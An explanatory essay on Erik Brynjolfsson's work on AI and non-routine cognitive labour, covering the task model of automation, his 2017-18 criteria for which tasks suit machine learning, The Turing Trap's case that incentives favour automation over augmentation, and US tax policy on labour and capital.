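# Erik Brynjolfsson on AI and non-routine cognitive work

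## Routine work and "The Second Machine Age", 2003 to 2014

Erik Brynjolfsson is an economist who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1990 to 2020 and now directs the Digital Economy Lab at Stanford University. He argues that machine learning, in which a computer learns a task from examples, can do mental work that earlier computers could not, and that businesses and governments have too strong an incentive to use it to replace people.

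### The task theory

Brynjolfsson's argument grew out of an older theory of what computers do at work. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) set out to explain why firms and industries that bought more computers also employed more graduates, which nobody had yet done. They proposed studying tasks, the separate pieces of work that make up a job, instead of job titles and diplomas.

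A task is routine, in their usage, if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. It is non-routine if people do it without understanding the rules well enough to write them as computer code. They took the idea from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Most adults can read a scrawled cheque, for example, but in 2003 no programmer could set down how they do it. Tasks also divide into cognitive ones, which handle information, and manual ones. That gives four kinds of work, each with its own prediction:

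| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| **Cognitive** | Record-keeping: computers replace much of the labour | Medical diagnosis: computers make the labour more valuable |
| **Manual** | Repetitive assembly: machines replace much of the labour | Truck driving: little effect either way |

Economists call a machine a substitute for a worker when it does what the worker did, so the same output needs less of that person's labour. They call it a complement when it makes the worker's labour more valuable. The same machine can be a substitute for one worker and a complement to another. A restaurant that buys a dishwasher needs fewer hours from whoever washed up by hand, but the cook no longer runs out of clean pans and can serve more meals in an evening.

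The formal model is short. Output Q is

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

where L_R is routine labour, L_N is non-routine labour, C is computer capital and β is a number between 0 and 1. Routine labour and computers sit in the same bracket, added together, so a firm can swap one for the other and will use whichever is cheaper. When the price of computing falls, pay for routine work falls with it, and some workers move to non-routine tasks. Non-routine labour multiplies the bracket. More computing therefore raises what an extra hour of problem-solving produces, as a better literature search improves a lawyer's research.

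The formula predicts rising pay for problem-solvers on the assumption that C belongs only in the first term. If computers could also do non-routine work, C would belong in the second term too, and the prediction would no longer follow. Brynjolfsson's later work is largely about that possibility.

Autor and colleagues tested the model by matching a US government catalogue of job requirements to census and survey records from 1960 to 1998. They scored each group of workers by its place in the 1960 ranking for each kind of task, so the average worker began at the 50th percentile. By 1998 the average had risen to about the 59th percentile for analytic non-routine work and the 62nd for interactive non-routine work, such as managing people. It had fallen to the 44th for routine cognitive work. The shifts were concentrated in industries that computerised quickly and were small in the 1960s, before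 most firms had computers. The economists estimated that the model explains 60% of the shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998.

This is good evidence of a pattern but weaker evidence of a cause. The economists noted that the ideal test would compare two identical economies, only one of which got cheap computers. In their simplest comparison, across 140 industries, computer use accounts for no more than 12% of the variation in any decade.

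They also limited their claim to the computers of the time. They wrote that non-routine cognitive tasks "do not (yet) lend themselves to computerization", and they mentioned neural networks in a footnote as a technology under development that had so far played little part. Readers who took the theory as a permanent boundary between people and machines went beyond that claim.

### Steam for the mind

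Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, a colleague at MIT, came to think that computers were crossing the boundary. They first said so in a short book, *Race Against the Machine* (2011), and developed the idea at greater length in *The Second Machine Age*. In the later book, Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2014) claim that computers are doing for mental power what the steam engine and its successors did for muscle power. Their first machine age is the Industrial Revolution. In a passage from the opening chapter, reprinted in the magazine *Policy Options*, they point out that engineers needed generations to make steam engines good enough to power that revolution. Computers also needed a long period of development, they write, and the main building blocks were now in place.

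They expect the change to come suddenly because computing power grows by repeated doubling. WBUR's *Can We Win The 'Race Against The Machine'?* includes an extract from their 2011 book that retells the fable of the inventor who asks a ruler for one grain of rice on the first square of a chessboard, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The total is unremarkable for the first half of the board and absurdly large after that. They start the count for computers in 1958, when US statisticians first listed information technology as a category of business investment, and assume that computing power doubles every 18 months. On that assumption, computers entered the second half of the board in 2006, after 32 doublings. They admit that nobody can fix the date precisely, and a different starting year would change it. The fable shows why steady doubling might surprise experts, but it gives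 no way to predict which tasks computers will take over, or when.

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, disputed the comparison with steam. According to a 2014 essay on the book in the British magazine Prospect, he pointed out that US productivity grew by 2.36% a year from 1891 to 1972 but by only 1.59% a year from 1972 to 2012, the computer decades. He called driverless cars "so minor compared to the invention of the car itself". The essay argues that the great inventions of 1879 took about three decades to speed up productivity growth, so weak figures in 2012 did not settle much. It also fairly criticizes the book for relying on "anecdote, theory and extrapolation". Gordon's figures concern how much richer computers make a country, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee had a better example for the separate question of whether computers can do a particular piece of human work.

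### The driving example

In 2004 Levy and Murnane published *The New Division of Labor*, a book about which work people would keep. They arranged tasks along a line from arithmetic to recognising patterns whose rules nobody can state, and put driving in traffic at the pattern-recognition end. A truck driver turning left across oncoming cars weighs so many things at once, they wrote, that "it is hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" behind the behaviour. A race for driverless vehicles that year supported their view. The Pentagon's research agency held it over 150 miles of empty desert, and the best entrant failed to complete eight miles.

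In the second chapter of "The Second Machine Age" (2014), Brynjolfsson and McAfee recall having been sure, only a few years earlier, that computers would not be able to drive. In October 2010 Google announced that its modified Toyota Priuses had driven more than 1,000 miles on American roads with no human involvement, and more than 140,000 with only minor help from the person at the wheel. The extract in WBUR shows that by 2011 Brynjolfsson and McAfee had changed their minds and thought the challenge "largely" met. In the summer of 2012 they rode in a Google self-driving car down Highway 101 in Silicon Valley, with Google staff aboard. The car kept to the speed limit and stopped and started with the traffic. They found the trip rather boring and came back sharing the engineers' confidence.

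Levy and Murnane had been right that driving is very hard to program. Google's engineers gave the software detailed road records from the company's mapping projects and live readings from cameras, radar and laser sensors, then had it track every nearby object and predict where that object was likely to go. This meant they did not need to discover the rules in a driver's head. Part of the solution was already in the 2003 paper, where Autor and colleagues cite the economist Herbert Simon's remark that control of the environment is a substitute for flexibility, since mapping a road in advance partly controls the car's environment.

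Driving is an awkward example for a thesis about mental work because the 2003 table lists it as manual, but the difficulty was always almost entirely in seeing and judging rather than in turning the wheel. The 2011 book's language examples are translation software, which about 90% of the customers and staff in one company's trial found useful, and IBM's Watson, which beat the two best players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. These successes are narrower than the one in driving, since the translated chats all concerned one company's products and quiz questions have right answers.

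Google's project became Waymo, which now runs a commercial taxi service without drivers. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Sataua (2026) reported for Fortune in November that the company gives more than half a million rides a week. By Waymo's own count, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found fewer crashes, with 1.28 per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The advantage varies by city, from 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles to 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

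Waymo's freeway service has gone less well. It began carrying passengers on California freeways only in November 2025, fifteen years after Google's announcement. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101, the highway used for the 2012 ride. Separately, in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard" and barred it on November 11. Waymo, which says there were no injuries or collisions, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. City rides continue.

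So Brynjolfsson and McAfee were right about the direction of change but expected it too soon. Computers can now handle ordinary traffic, including left turns. Roadworks and improvised police manoeuvres still cause trouble, perhaps because the road no longer matches the map. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that remote staff step in when cars run into problems, and that he would call the result "highly automated" rather than autonomous.

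### Workers in the 2014 book

In the first chapter of *The Second Machine Age*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee give the book's best-known warning about jobs. They write that there has never been a better time to be a worker with special skills or the right education, and never a worse one to have only "ordinary" skills to offer, because computers and robots are taking on those skills so quickly. "Ordinary" differs from "routine" in the 2003 theory, which held that workers were safe if nobody could write down the rules of what they did. In the book, safety depends on staying ahead of what machines can do as they improve.

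Chapter 11 of "The Second Machine Age" describes three ways technological unemployment could come about. John Maynard Keynes gave it that name in 1930, meaning unemployment that arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it.

Demand for a product may not grow much when automation lowers its price. Suppose a machine lets ten people do the work of twenty. If customers respond to the lower price by buying twice as much, all twenty can keep their jobs. If they buy hardly any more, as with household lighting once a home is bright enough, ten of the workers lose their jobs.

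Technology may also change too fast for workers and companies, which need years to retrain and reorganise. Keynes expected a "temporary phase of maladjustment", but that phase may not end if the technology changes again before people have caught up.

In a textbook market, a worker undercut by a machine accepts lower pay until somebody hires him. In the bleakest case, that wage could be too low to live on, or nobody would hire him at any wage. The authors borrow a comparison from the economist Wassily Leontief, who thought human labour might be displaced as farm horses were by the tractor. The 2003 model could not produce this outcome, because it assumes that every worker is at least somewhat productive at non-routine tasks and always has work. Prospect described mass unemployment as improbable for some decades, noting that employment had held up well even as routine jobs declined.

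In chapter 12, on what people should learn, Brynjolfsson and McAfee name the mental abilities in which they expected people to keep an advantage over machines. One was ideation, or coming up with good new ideas. They had seen programs that wrote clean prose but none that could decide what to write about next, and attempts at software that writes good software had failed badly. They also listed the most complex forms of communication and "large-frame" pattern recognition, which draws on many senses and a wide context at once. In an interview that February, *Are robots outsmarting us?* (Brynjolfsson and McAfee, 2014), McAfee said that machines were poor negotiators, could not lead a team and were clumsy at picking things up. He added that nobody knew how quickly that would change.

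AI can now do much of this work. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text, write working software and hold long conversations on subjects nobody prepared them for. AI systems have also produced original mathematical proofs, which is ideation by any ordinary standard. Progress in large-frame pattern recognition is mixed. A Waymo combines several kinds of sensor well enough to cross a city, but it can still misread a police traffic break. Leading a team of people and working with one's hands in unfamiliar places remain mostly human. Undark's *Five Questions for Erik Brynjolfsson* (2017) reports that AI had already advanced faster than the authors expected, well before language models became widely used.

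### Racing with machines

In *The Second Machine Age*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee recommend that people look for work in which they and a computer together do better than either alone. They do not argue, as a common summary has it, that machines complemented people in the first machine age and must become substitutes for them in the second. Chapter 12, "Learning to Race with Machines", uses freestyle chess as its model, in which players may use any computer help they like. In a 2005 tournament, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters who also had machines, because the amateurs were better at working with theirs. The example is now dated, since chess programs have become so strong that a human partner adds little.

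Brynjolfsson left the outcome just as open in interviews. In the February conversation he described technologies that can "augment, automate all sorts of cognitive tasks", and said that progress could leave even a majority of people worse off. He called that "possible, but not necessary", and said it would depend on how people changed their skills, companies and institutions. Later in 2014, in *What does the second machine age mean for our jobs?*, he told the World Economic Forum that it was not clear whether people would complement the new machines or be crowded out by them.

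## Which tasks machine learning can do: the criteria of 2017 and 2018

*The Second Machine Age* gave striking examples of what computers had learned to do, but no way to tell which tasks would come next. Brynjolfsson offered one in two short papers that readers often confuse because their titles are nearly the same. In *What can machine learning do?*, published in *Science* in December 2017, Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, listed eight features that make a task suitable for machine learning. In *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, published the following May, Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Daniel Rock, then a doctoral student at MIT, turned the list into a score and applied it to almost every occupation in the United States.

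### Polanyi's paradox

Both papers start from the obstacle that protected non-routine work in the 2003 theory. Programmers cannot write down rules that people follow without knowing them. David Autor, who had helped to write that theory, named the obstacle Polanyi's paradox in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). His examples include cracking an egg on the edge of a bowl, recognising a bird from a glimpse and writing a persuasive paragraph.

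Brynjolfsson still held the 2003 view that computers usually make non-routine cognitive work more valuable. He thought that journalists and expert commentators focused on the jobs machines take over and ignored this effect.

He also described two ways round the paradox. One is to simplify the machine's surroundings, as Google did by mapping roads in advance. In warehouses that use the Kiva system, which Amazon bought in 2012, robots carry shelves across a level floor to people, who pick out the goods. The other is machine learning. Nobody can write a rule that picks out chairs, since some chairs have no back or no legs, and a looser rule lets in tables. A program can instead use a large set of labelled pictures to estimate statistically which features make an object likely to be a chair.

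Autor questioned how far this would go. He gave the example of a chair, which is made for a person to sit on. A traffic cone looks a little like a chair, but anyone who considers human anatomy can tell that it isn't made for sitting. He reported that some researchers expected machine learning to match people as data and computing power grew, while others expected it to be right on average but miss the most important exceptions.

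Three years later, Brynjolfsson and Mitchell could cite better results. The error rate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, had fallen from more than 30% in 2010 to less than 3%, compared with about 5% for people. They also pointed out that a program can do better than experts instead of only copying them. A program that learns to diagnose skin cancer from doctors' opinions will pick up the doctors' mistakes, but one that learns from later biopsy results can become more accurate than the doctors.

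Autor had described machine learning as a way to infer the hidden rules that people follow. In *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics* (2018), the Oxford economist Daniel Susskind replied that many systems follow rules no person uses. For example, AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It won the second game after placing a stone on the fifth line from the edge, which experts had long considered an awful move. If machines can find their own rules, it matters much less whether people can explain theirs. Susskind concluded that displaced workers would find fewer kinds of task to move into than the older theory had suggested.

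I think Susskind has the better of this exchange, since copying people's hidden rules could not by itself produce a program that beats them.

Autor's view has also changed. In an essay for the magazine *Noema*, he wrote that AI can combine rules with acquired experience, and so could help workers such as nurses and paralegals take on decisions now left to doctors and lawyers. He called this an argument about what is possible, not a forecast.

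### A new framework

Brynjolfsson and Mitchell wrote that the division between routine and non-routine tasks "did a very effective job" of describing the last wave of automation. But they argued that the tasks that suit machine learning are often different, so extrapolating from the past would mislead people and "a new framework is needed".

One of their examples is persuading customers to buy, which the 2003 theory would have classed as non-routine. A company with a large store of online sales chats has a record of what each customer asked, what the salesperson answered and whether a sale followed. A simple chatbot can learn from that record which answers to common questions tend to lead to sales, without anyone having to explain why they work.

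Software can also do some design work. An engineer can specify the weight, strength and cooling rate of a new heat exchanger, and a program can then try a great many shapes, test each against those requirements in a simulator, and keep the best. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell reported that such programs had produced designs that met the requirements more effectively than any human design and looked quite different from human work. They expected people to spend more of their time deciding on the requirements.

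The same reasoning applies to the different tasks within a single profession. A program can sort documents for a lawyer, they wrote, but interviewing witnesses or planning a winning strategy would be much harder for it.

### The eight criteria in late 2026

Brynjolfsson and Mitchell tied their criteria to the methods of the time, chiefly supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples paired with the right answers. They expected other methods to suit other tasks. The last column of the table gives the current status of each criterion.

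| A task suits machine learning if | Reason given in 2017 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It turns well-defined inputs into well-defined outputs | Programs learned links such as that between a loan application and the risk of default | Mostly gone |
| Large digital sets of examples exist or can be made | More examples give more accurate results | Holds for robots, weaker for text |
| It has clear goals and feedback | The program needs a measure of success, though not a method | Holds |
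| It needs no long reasoning from broad background knowledge | Programs were good at associations and poor at complex planning | Gone |
| Nobody needs a detailed explanation | A decision could depend on hundreds of millions of numbers inside the network | Partly holds |
| People can tolerate errors | Statistical methods rarely reach 100% accuracy | Holds where nothing can check the answer |
| What the program learns does not change quickly | Old examples stop resembling new cases | Partly holds |
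| It needs no dexterity or mobility | Robots were clumsy outside controlled settings | Holds |

Machine learning has most clearly overcome the limit on long reasoning. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had produced with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

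Brynjolfsson and Mitchell made an exception for chess and Go, because a computer can simulate those games perfectly and generate millions of practice examples. A proof checker does something similar for mathematics, since it shows at once whether a step is valid. The Riemann proof therefore shows that length is no barrier when a machine can check the steps. It is weaker evidence about long plans that nobody can test along the way, such as a company's strategy for the next decade.

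That is why the criterion about clear goals has lasted so well. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) puts it in economic terms: an answer must be cheap to produce, and a person must also be able to check it at a reasonable cost. A venture capitalist's decision may take years to prove right or wrong, which makes it very expensive to check even if the checking takes little working time. A programmer, by contrast, can often test software in seconds.

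The Riemann proof also shows that a result can be correct without being understood. Two days after the proof's release, KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) reported that nobody had yet understood it. Language models can now give reasons for their answers in ordinary prose, which the image classifiers of 2017 could not. But a convincing reason may not show how the network reached the answer, and a court or a patient may need to know that.

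Language models have weakened two other criteria. Users can ask for a letter, a program or a plan in everyday words, without first defining the inputs and outputs. The models also learn from general text, so they can do many tasks for which nobody has collected examples. Some kinds of change are also easier to handle, since a user can paste in a new regulation instead of waiting for someone to retrain the model. Waymo's trouble with roadworks shows that fast change in the physical world is harder to handle.

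Robots have no comparable store of data about handling objects. The founders of Dexory, which makes a warehouse robot, told Fortune that physical AI is "a thousand percent" behind digital AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*). The figure is rhetorical, but shipments also suggest that physical AI is behind. Makers shipped about 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier (古月, 2026, *机器人开始“上班”了，但“顶班”还差最后几毫米*, on the Chinese business site Caijing). Only 13% went into manufacturing and 5% into warehouses and logistics. Most went to entertainment, education and data collection.

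Reliability is a large part of the problem. A robot that gets each movement right 99% of the time will complete ten in a row only about 90% of the time. 古月 reported that advanced robot hands with touch sensors last between a few weeks and three months in continuous factory use, and that one maker put its robots' output at 50% to 70% of a person's. Robot hands are getting cheaper, but Wang (2026) found in *Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still want proof* that makers had not yet shown the hands could do industrial work reliably at a competitive cost.

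In 2017 Brynjolfsson and Mitchell attributed robots' difficulty with physical tasks to their hardware rather than to machine learning. That explanation now looks incomplete. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot company Unitree, said in November 2026 that AI models still handle physical contact poorly in the "last few millimetres" of a task. He expected a solution within one to three years.

### Scoring the American economy

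For the 2018 paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues expanded the criteria into 23 statements about a task, such as that it requires complex, abstract reasoning or wide-ranging conversation. They took their tasks from O*NET, a US government database that describes what people do in each occupation. It listed about 18,000 tasks in some 960 occupations, though the paper's own counts vary a little. Many of these tasks are versions of the same activity, so there were 2,069 distinct activities to rate.

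People recruited through the online platform CrowdFlower rated each activity on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The economists averaged the ratings into a score for suitability for machine learning (SML), where 5 is the most suitable. They then combined the scores of the tasks in each occupation.

The average occupation scored 3.47, and economists scored 3.46. Massage therapists scored lowest, at 2.78, followed by animal scientists and archaeologists. Concierges and mechanical drafters scored highest, at 3.90, just ahead of morticians and funeral directors. Most occupations had at least some suitable tasks, but few if any had only suitable tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concluded that machine learning would change many jobs but fully automate hardly any.

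The ranking of occupations is less reliable than that general conclusion. Occupations' scores were close together, with a standard deviation of only 0.11. Half of all occupations scored between 3.40 and 3.50, so a tiny change in the ratings could move a job past hundreds of others. Scores for individual tasks varied more, from 2.38 to 4.48, but averaging the tasks in each job removes much of that variation.

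Averaging the statements can also hide a decisive obstacle. If raters change their answer to one of 23 statements from 5 to 1, the score falls by only 0.17, even if that one obstacle makes automation impossible. This may help to explain why funeral directors scored near the top. Comforting people is a good part of their work, and Brynjolfsson said in *reinventing jobs*, a 2019 MIT Better World article, that low-scoring tasks often involve "empathy, human relations, persuasion, teamwork, care, and comforting".

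The economists acknowledged that the score covers only technical feasibility and leaves out cost, law, custom and the other factors that decide whether a firm adopts a technology. They also said that the statements would need updating as machine learning improved. They now do, because language models are good at abstract reasoning and wide-ranging conversation, both of which counted against a task in 2018.

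The link with pay was weak. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relationship, an occupation's SML score had a correlation of −0.14 with its place in the wage ranking and 0.10 with its rank by total wages paid. The economists took this as a sign that machine learning might affect different workers from the last wave of automation, which had hit routine office jobs in the middle of the pay scale. The scores evidently did not settle who would be affected. Two years later, with revised scores for 950 occupations, Brynjolfsson (2020), in *Using Big Data to Understand the Workforce*, told a workshop that machine learning would affect all groups "but especially lower wage workers".

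### From tasks to jobs

Even a perfect score would not show whether employment in an occupation will rise or fall. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell listed six economic factors that decide this. One is substitution, the direct effect. Another is the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly customers respond when the product becomes cheaper. An elasticity of −0.5 means a 1% price cut raises sales by about 0.5%.

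The two can be combined in an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose AI halves both the labour needed for each unit and the price, and that the elasticity, ε, stays constant. Then

new employment ÷ old employment = ½ × (½)^ε

The first ½ is the labour saved on each unit, and (½)^ε is the growth in sales.

| Elasticity | Sales, compared with before | Employment, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
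| −0.5 | 141% | 71% |
| −1 | 200% | 100% |
| −1.5 | 283% | 141% |

The same machine therefore cuts jobs by almost a third in one market and increases them by two-fifths in another. This assumes that customers receive the whole saving. If the price falls by only a quarter, employment drops to about 77% of its old level even at an elasticity of −1.5.

The other factors work less directly. Automating one task can raise demand for work that complements it, as automatic calculation did for programming. Automation can also raise incomes, and people may spend the extra money on things such as restaurant meals. The supply of labour determines whether a change in demand mainly affects pay or employment. Many people can already drive for a ride-hailing company, so extra demand there mostly adds drivers, whereas a shortage of data scientists mostly raises their pay. Finally, firms redesign the way they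 work, which can take years or decades. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell contrasted self-driving trucks, which might need new traffic laws and insurance rules, with call centres, where a virtual assistant could replace a human one with relatively little redesign.

The 2018 paper puts most emphasis on redesigning jobs, because most jobs mix tasks that suit machine learning with tasks that don't. Radiologists have 27 tasks in O*NET, including reading images, examining patients, giving sedation and planning treatment. If a program can read images at almost no cost, radiologists who still read them have less time for the work that only a person can do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argued that firms would gain most by splitting such jobs up and regrouping the tasks. They also noticed a drawback for workers. Machines most easily learn tasks whose results are easy to measure, so the regrouped jobs may consist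 of work that is harder to judge fairly, and workers would bear more of the risk of a bad assessment.

In 2014, Autor had questioned whether the tasks in a job could be separated so easily. His example was a technical-support worker who knows only what is on the screen. The computer looks up the known faults and the worker makes polite conversation, so the caller has no one who can solve the problem. He expected many mid-level jobs, including those of nurse technicians and electricians, to survive because the technical and human parts are worth more when one person does both. The SML scores can measure how much the tasks within a job differ, but not how much quality a firm would lose by separating them.

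## "The Turing Trap", 2022: why he expects too much automation

After the 2018 scores, which were about what machine learning could do, Brynjolfsson turned to what people choose to do with it. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) argues that researchers, managers and governments all have too strong an incentive to replace workers with AI, and that the workers who lose out may be unable to reverse the result.

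The title refers to Alan Turing, the British mathematician who in 1950 proposed judging a machine's intelligence by whether people could tell its answers from a person's. Brynjolfsson thinks this idea has guided AI research ever since. He calls the goal "human-like" AI rather than the more common "human-level" because intelligence has no single scale. For example, a pocket calculator from the 1970s multiplies better than anyone alive.

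### How workers could get stuck

Brynjolfsson distinguishes automation, in which a machine does a task that people already do, from augmentation, in which a machine lets people do more or do things they could not do before. Both raise output per hour of work, but he expects the gains from each to be shared differently.

A machine that imitates workers substitutes for them, so they have less power to ask for a raise. If the machine complements workers instead, the employer still needs them and will pay them more, as a builder pays more for someone with a bulldozer than for someone with a shovel. Brynjolfsson argues that augmenting workers in this way mattered far more than replacing them for most of the past two centuries, and points to median wages, which have grown more than tenfold since 1820.

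No one person can know enough to run even a medium-sized business, so firms have had to rely on what many people know, and this has spread power around. A nurse cannot hand over her experience to her employer, even if she wants to. But once somebody has turned knowledge into documents or software, a company can own it, copy it and collect it in one place.

Brynjolfsson supports this step with the theory of incomplete contracts, which the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore set out in papers from 1986 and 1990. No contract can cover everything that might happen at work, so people have to bargain when something unforeseen comes up. Whoever controls something the business cannot do without has more bargaining power. Suppose only one technician knows how to restart a factory's old furnace. She can ask for more pay, and the owners will listen to her when they plan repairs.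 If they put her method into a program, she loses that power even if she keeps her job.

Finally, Brynjolfsson argues that people whose work nobody needed would depend on the goodwill of those who owned the machines. A government could tax the owners and share the money out, but the owners would have gained political influence along with their wealth. He compares this with free trade, where economists proposed opening markets and compensating the workers who lost out, but the winners gained power and did not keep their side of the bargain. The Turing Trap is his name for the state in which people without power have no way to improve their position.

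This is the most speculative part of the argument. Pensioners do little paid work, yet in most rich democracies they have defended their state pensions well, because they vote. Unlike people who had never found work, they can also point to decades of contributions.

### Why three groups favour automation

Researchers like to copy human abilities in machines because a person who can do something proves it is possible. A professor who asks a student to match that ability with a machine knows the goal is achievable and useful. Inventing a task that neither people nor machines have ever done is much harder.

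Managers can replace a person with a machine on one task without redesigning the business, and a simple trial will show whether the change pays. Labour is almost every company's biggest cost, and cutting costs is often easier than finding new customers. Many investors also prefer businesses that can grow without hiring.

Brynjolfsson thinks these managers aim too low. He imagines that Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, had built machines 3,500 years ago that did all the work of his time, including herding sheep, making pots and bleeding the sick. The Greeks would have lived in leisure, but with ancient medicine and horse-drawn carts. Most of the value economies have created since then came from new goods and services. A bookshop that replaced its cashiers with robots would have saved a little money, whereas Amazon changed how people find and buy books. Replacing people is also difficult,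 since he and his colleagues had found no occupation that machine learning could take over completely.

The Greek example works only because the list of jobs leaves out inventing. Daedalus was an inventor, and machines that could do his job might eventually have discovered antibiotics. In 2022 it was reasonable to assume that people would still do the inventing. AI systems now produce original proofs, so automation could create new things as well as make existing ones cheaper.

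Governments encourage automation by taxing work more heavily than capital. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37% on income from work and 20% on long-term capital gains, the profit from selling an investment. Investors can also put off paying until they sell, and their heirs may never owe tax on the earlier gains. Brynjolfsson imagines two companies that each use AI to make a billion dollars in profit, one with a thousand employees and the other with none. The government collects corporate tax from both, but it collects payroll and income taxes only from the first company and its employees.

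### What he would change

Brynjolfsson wants Congress to end capital's tax advantage over labor. He sees a case for even taxing wages more lightly than investment income, for instance by expanding the earned income tax credit, which tops up low pay. He also wants governments to provide training or reward companies that do. Companies train too few people because a competitor can hire them afterwards. He cites an estimate that each dollar spent on machine learning may require nine dollars' worth of investment in people.

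He asks researchers to replace the Turing Test with practical benchmarks for systems that "exceed anything that could be done by humans alone". This is the weakest of the proposals, because a system can exceed human ability without benefiting from a human partner, as chess programs now do.

Brynjolfsson proposes removing or reversing the extra incentives to automate. "The solution is not to slow down technology", he writes.

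### Does the market favour automation?

In theory, competitive markets reach a point where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Brynjolfsson points out that this result does not hold when a decision affects outsiders or people can invent new products. An employer who automates does not pay for the harm a lost job can do to a worker's family and town, and he cites research on rising deaths from suicide, drugs and alcohol in the United States.

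This would lead the market to automate too much only if automation does more harm to outsiders than augmentation does for the same profit. Brynjolfsson does not compare the two harms. People also lose work in his own examples of augmentation, since a bulldozer replaces a crew using shovels and Amazon took customers from bookshops.

Other economists make a better argument for a tilt. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) mention a companion study in which firms automate too much even under neutral taxes, because some workers have the bargaining power to win extra pay. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour but could get only $20 elsewhere, and a machine can do the job for $25. The employer saves $5 an hour by buying the machine, but the economy loses $5 because it spends $25 on machinery to free labour worth $20. Augmentation gives the employer less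 chance of such a saving, since the worker stays and can still bargain.

### Taxes on workers and machines

The tax argument is easier to test, but Brynjolfsson's two headline rates aren't enough to test it, because a company normally pays 21% corporate tax before its shareholders make their gain. Of $100 in profit, that leaves $79, and a 20% tax on a $79 gain takes another $15.80. The total tax is $36.80, almost exactly the top rate on wages. The example of the two companies is also flawed, because the one with a thousand employees makes its billion after paying them. It therefore generates more income in total, and much of the additional tax falls on that additional income.

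Whether a manager hires one more worker or buys one more machine depends on how each is taxed. Acemoglu and colleagues estimated the effective tax rates, allowing for deductions and other details of the tax code. The rate on labour was 25.5% to 33.5%. The rate on equipment and software was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the tax cuts of 2017.

A gap of that size can make a wasteful machine cheaper for an employer than a worker. Suppose someone would do a job for $70 in take-home pay. With a 30% tax, the employer must spend $100. A machine that costs $90, with hardly any tax in the price, saves the employer money but uses more of the country's resources. The economists call automation that displaces workers for little gain in productivity "so-so automation".

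They calculated that the best tax rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital. These rates would raise employment by 4% and reduce the range of automated tasks by about the same proportion. Overall welfare would rise by much less, the equivalent of 0.38% of consumption. If Congress would not change the main rates, they favoured a tax that made automation worthwhile only where it cut costs by more than about 10%.

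These figures depend heavily on how much less people would save and invest if the government taxed capital more. The economists assumed a modest response of 0.65, meaning that investors supply 0.65% more capital when they keep 1% more of their return. When the paper appeared, Eric Zwick commented that an earlier study had put the figure between 6 and 14. Robert Hall suggested that with an unlimited response, the best tax on capital would be nearer 10% than 27%. Daron Acemoglu answered that the best studies found about 0.7, but agreed that the evidence was uncertain.

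Lawrence Katz, another commentator, doubted that tax officials could tell which machines replace workers. Zwick predicted that an automation tax would mainly create work for accountants. Acemoglu accepted that the idea needed rethinking and said the government could instead reduce its subsidies to capital and cut payroll taxes, which is close to what Brynjolfsson recommends.

It is less clear that cheaper capital has reduced employment. In *Capital Investment and Labor Demand*, Curtis, Garrett and colleagues used confidential census records to study tax breaks for investment by American manufacturers. Factories that benefited bought more equipment and hired more people, although wages and productivity did not grow. The new machines evidently needed workers to run them, but a program that answers a company's letters may not, so the result is only partial evidence about AI.

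Congress has since cut the tax on machines again. A 2025 law lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment and software at once, and makes that treatment permanent. Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) gives the effect on new corporate investment:

| Type of investment | Effective rate before the law | Effective rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 10.8% | 3.3% |
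| Ready-made software | 20.2% | 1.8% |
| Training in skills specific to the firm | 1.9% | 1.8% |

The method differs from that of the 2020 paper, so the two sets of figures cannot be combined into one series. The law also made the 2017 cuts in personal income tax permanent, but workers already had those in 2025. It added deductions for tips and overtime, which will end after 2028 unless Congress renews them, according to CBPP's *Overhyped Deductions for Tipped Income and Overtime Do Little for Workers*. So for most workers, the immediate change was in the tax on the machines that might replace them. This probably has little effect on behaviour, since the Congressional Research Service expects the faster deductions to raise business investment by about 1.4%.

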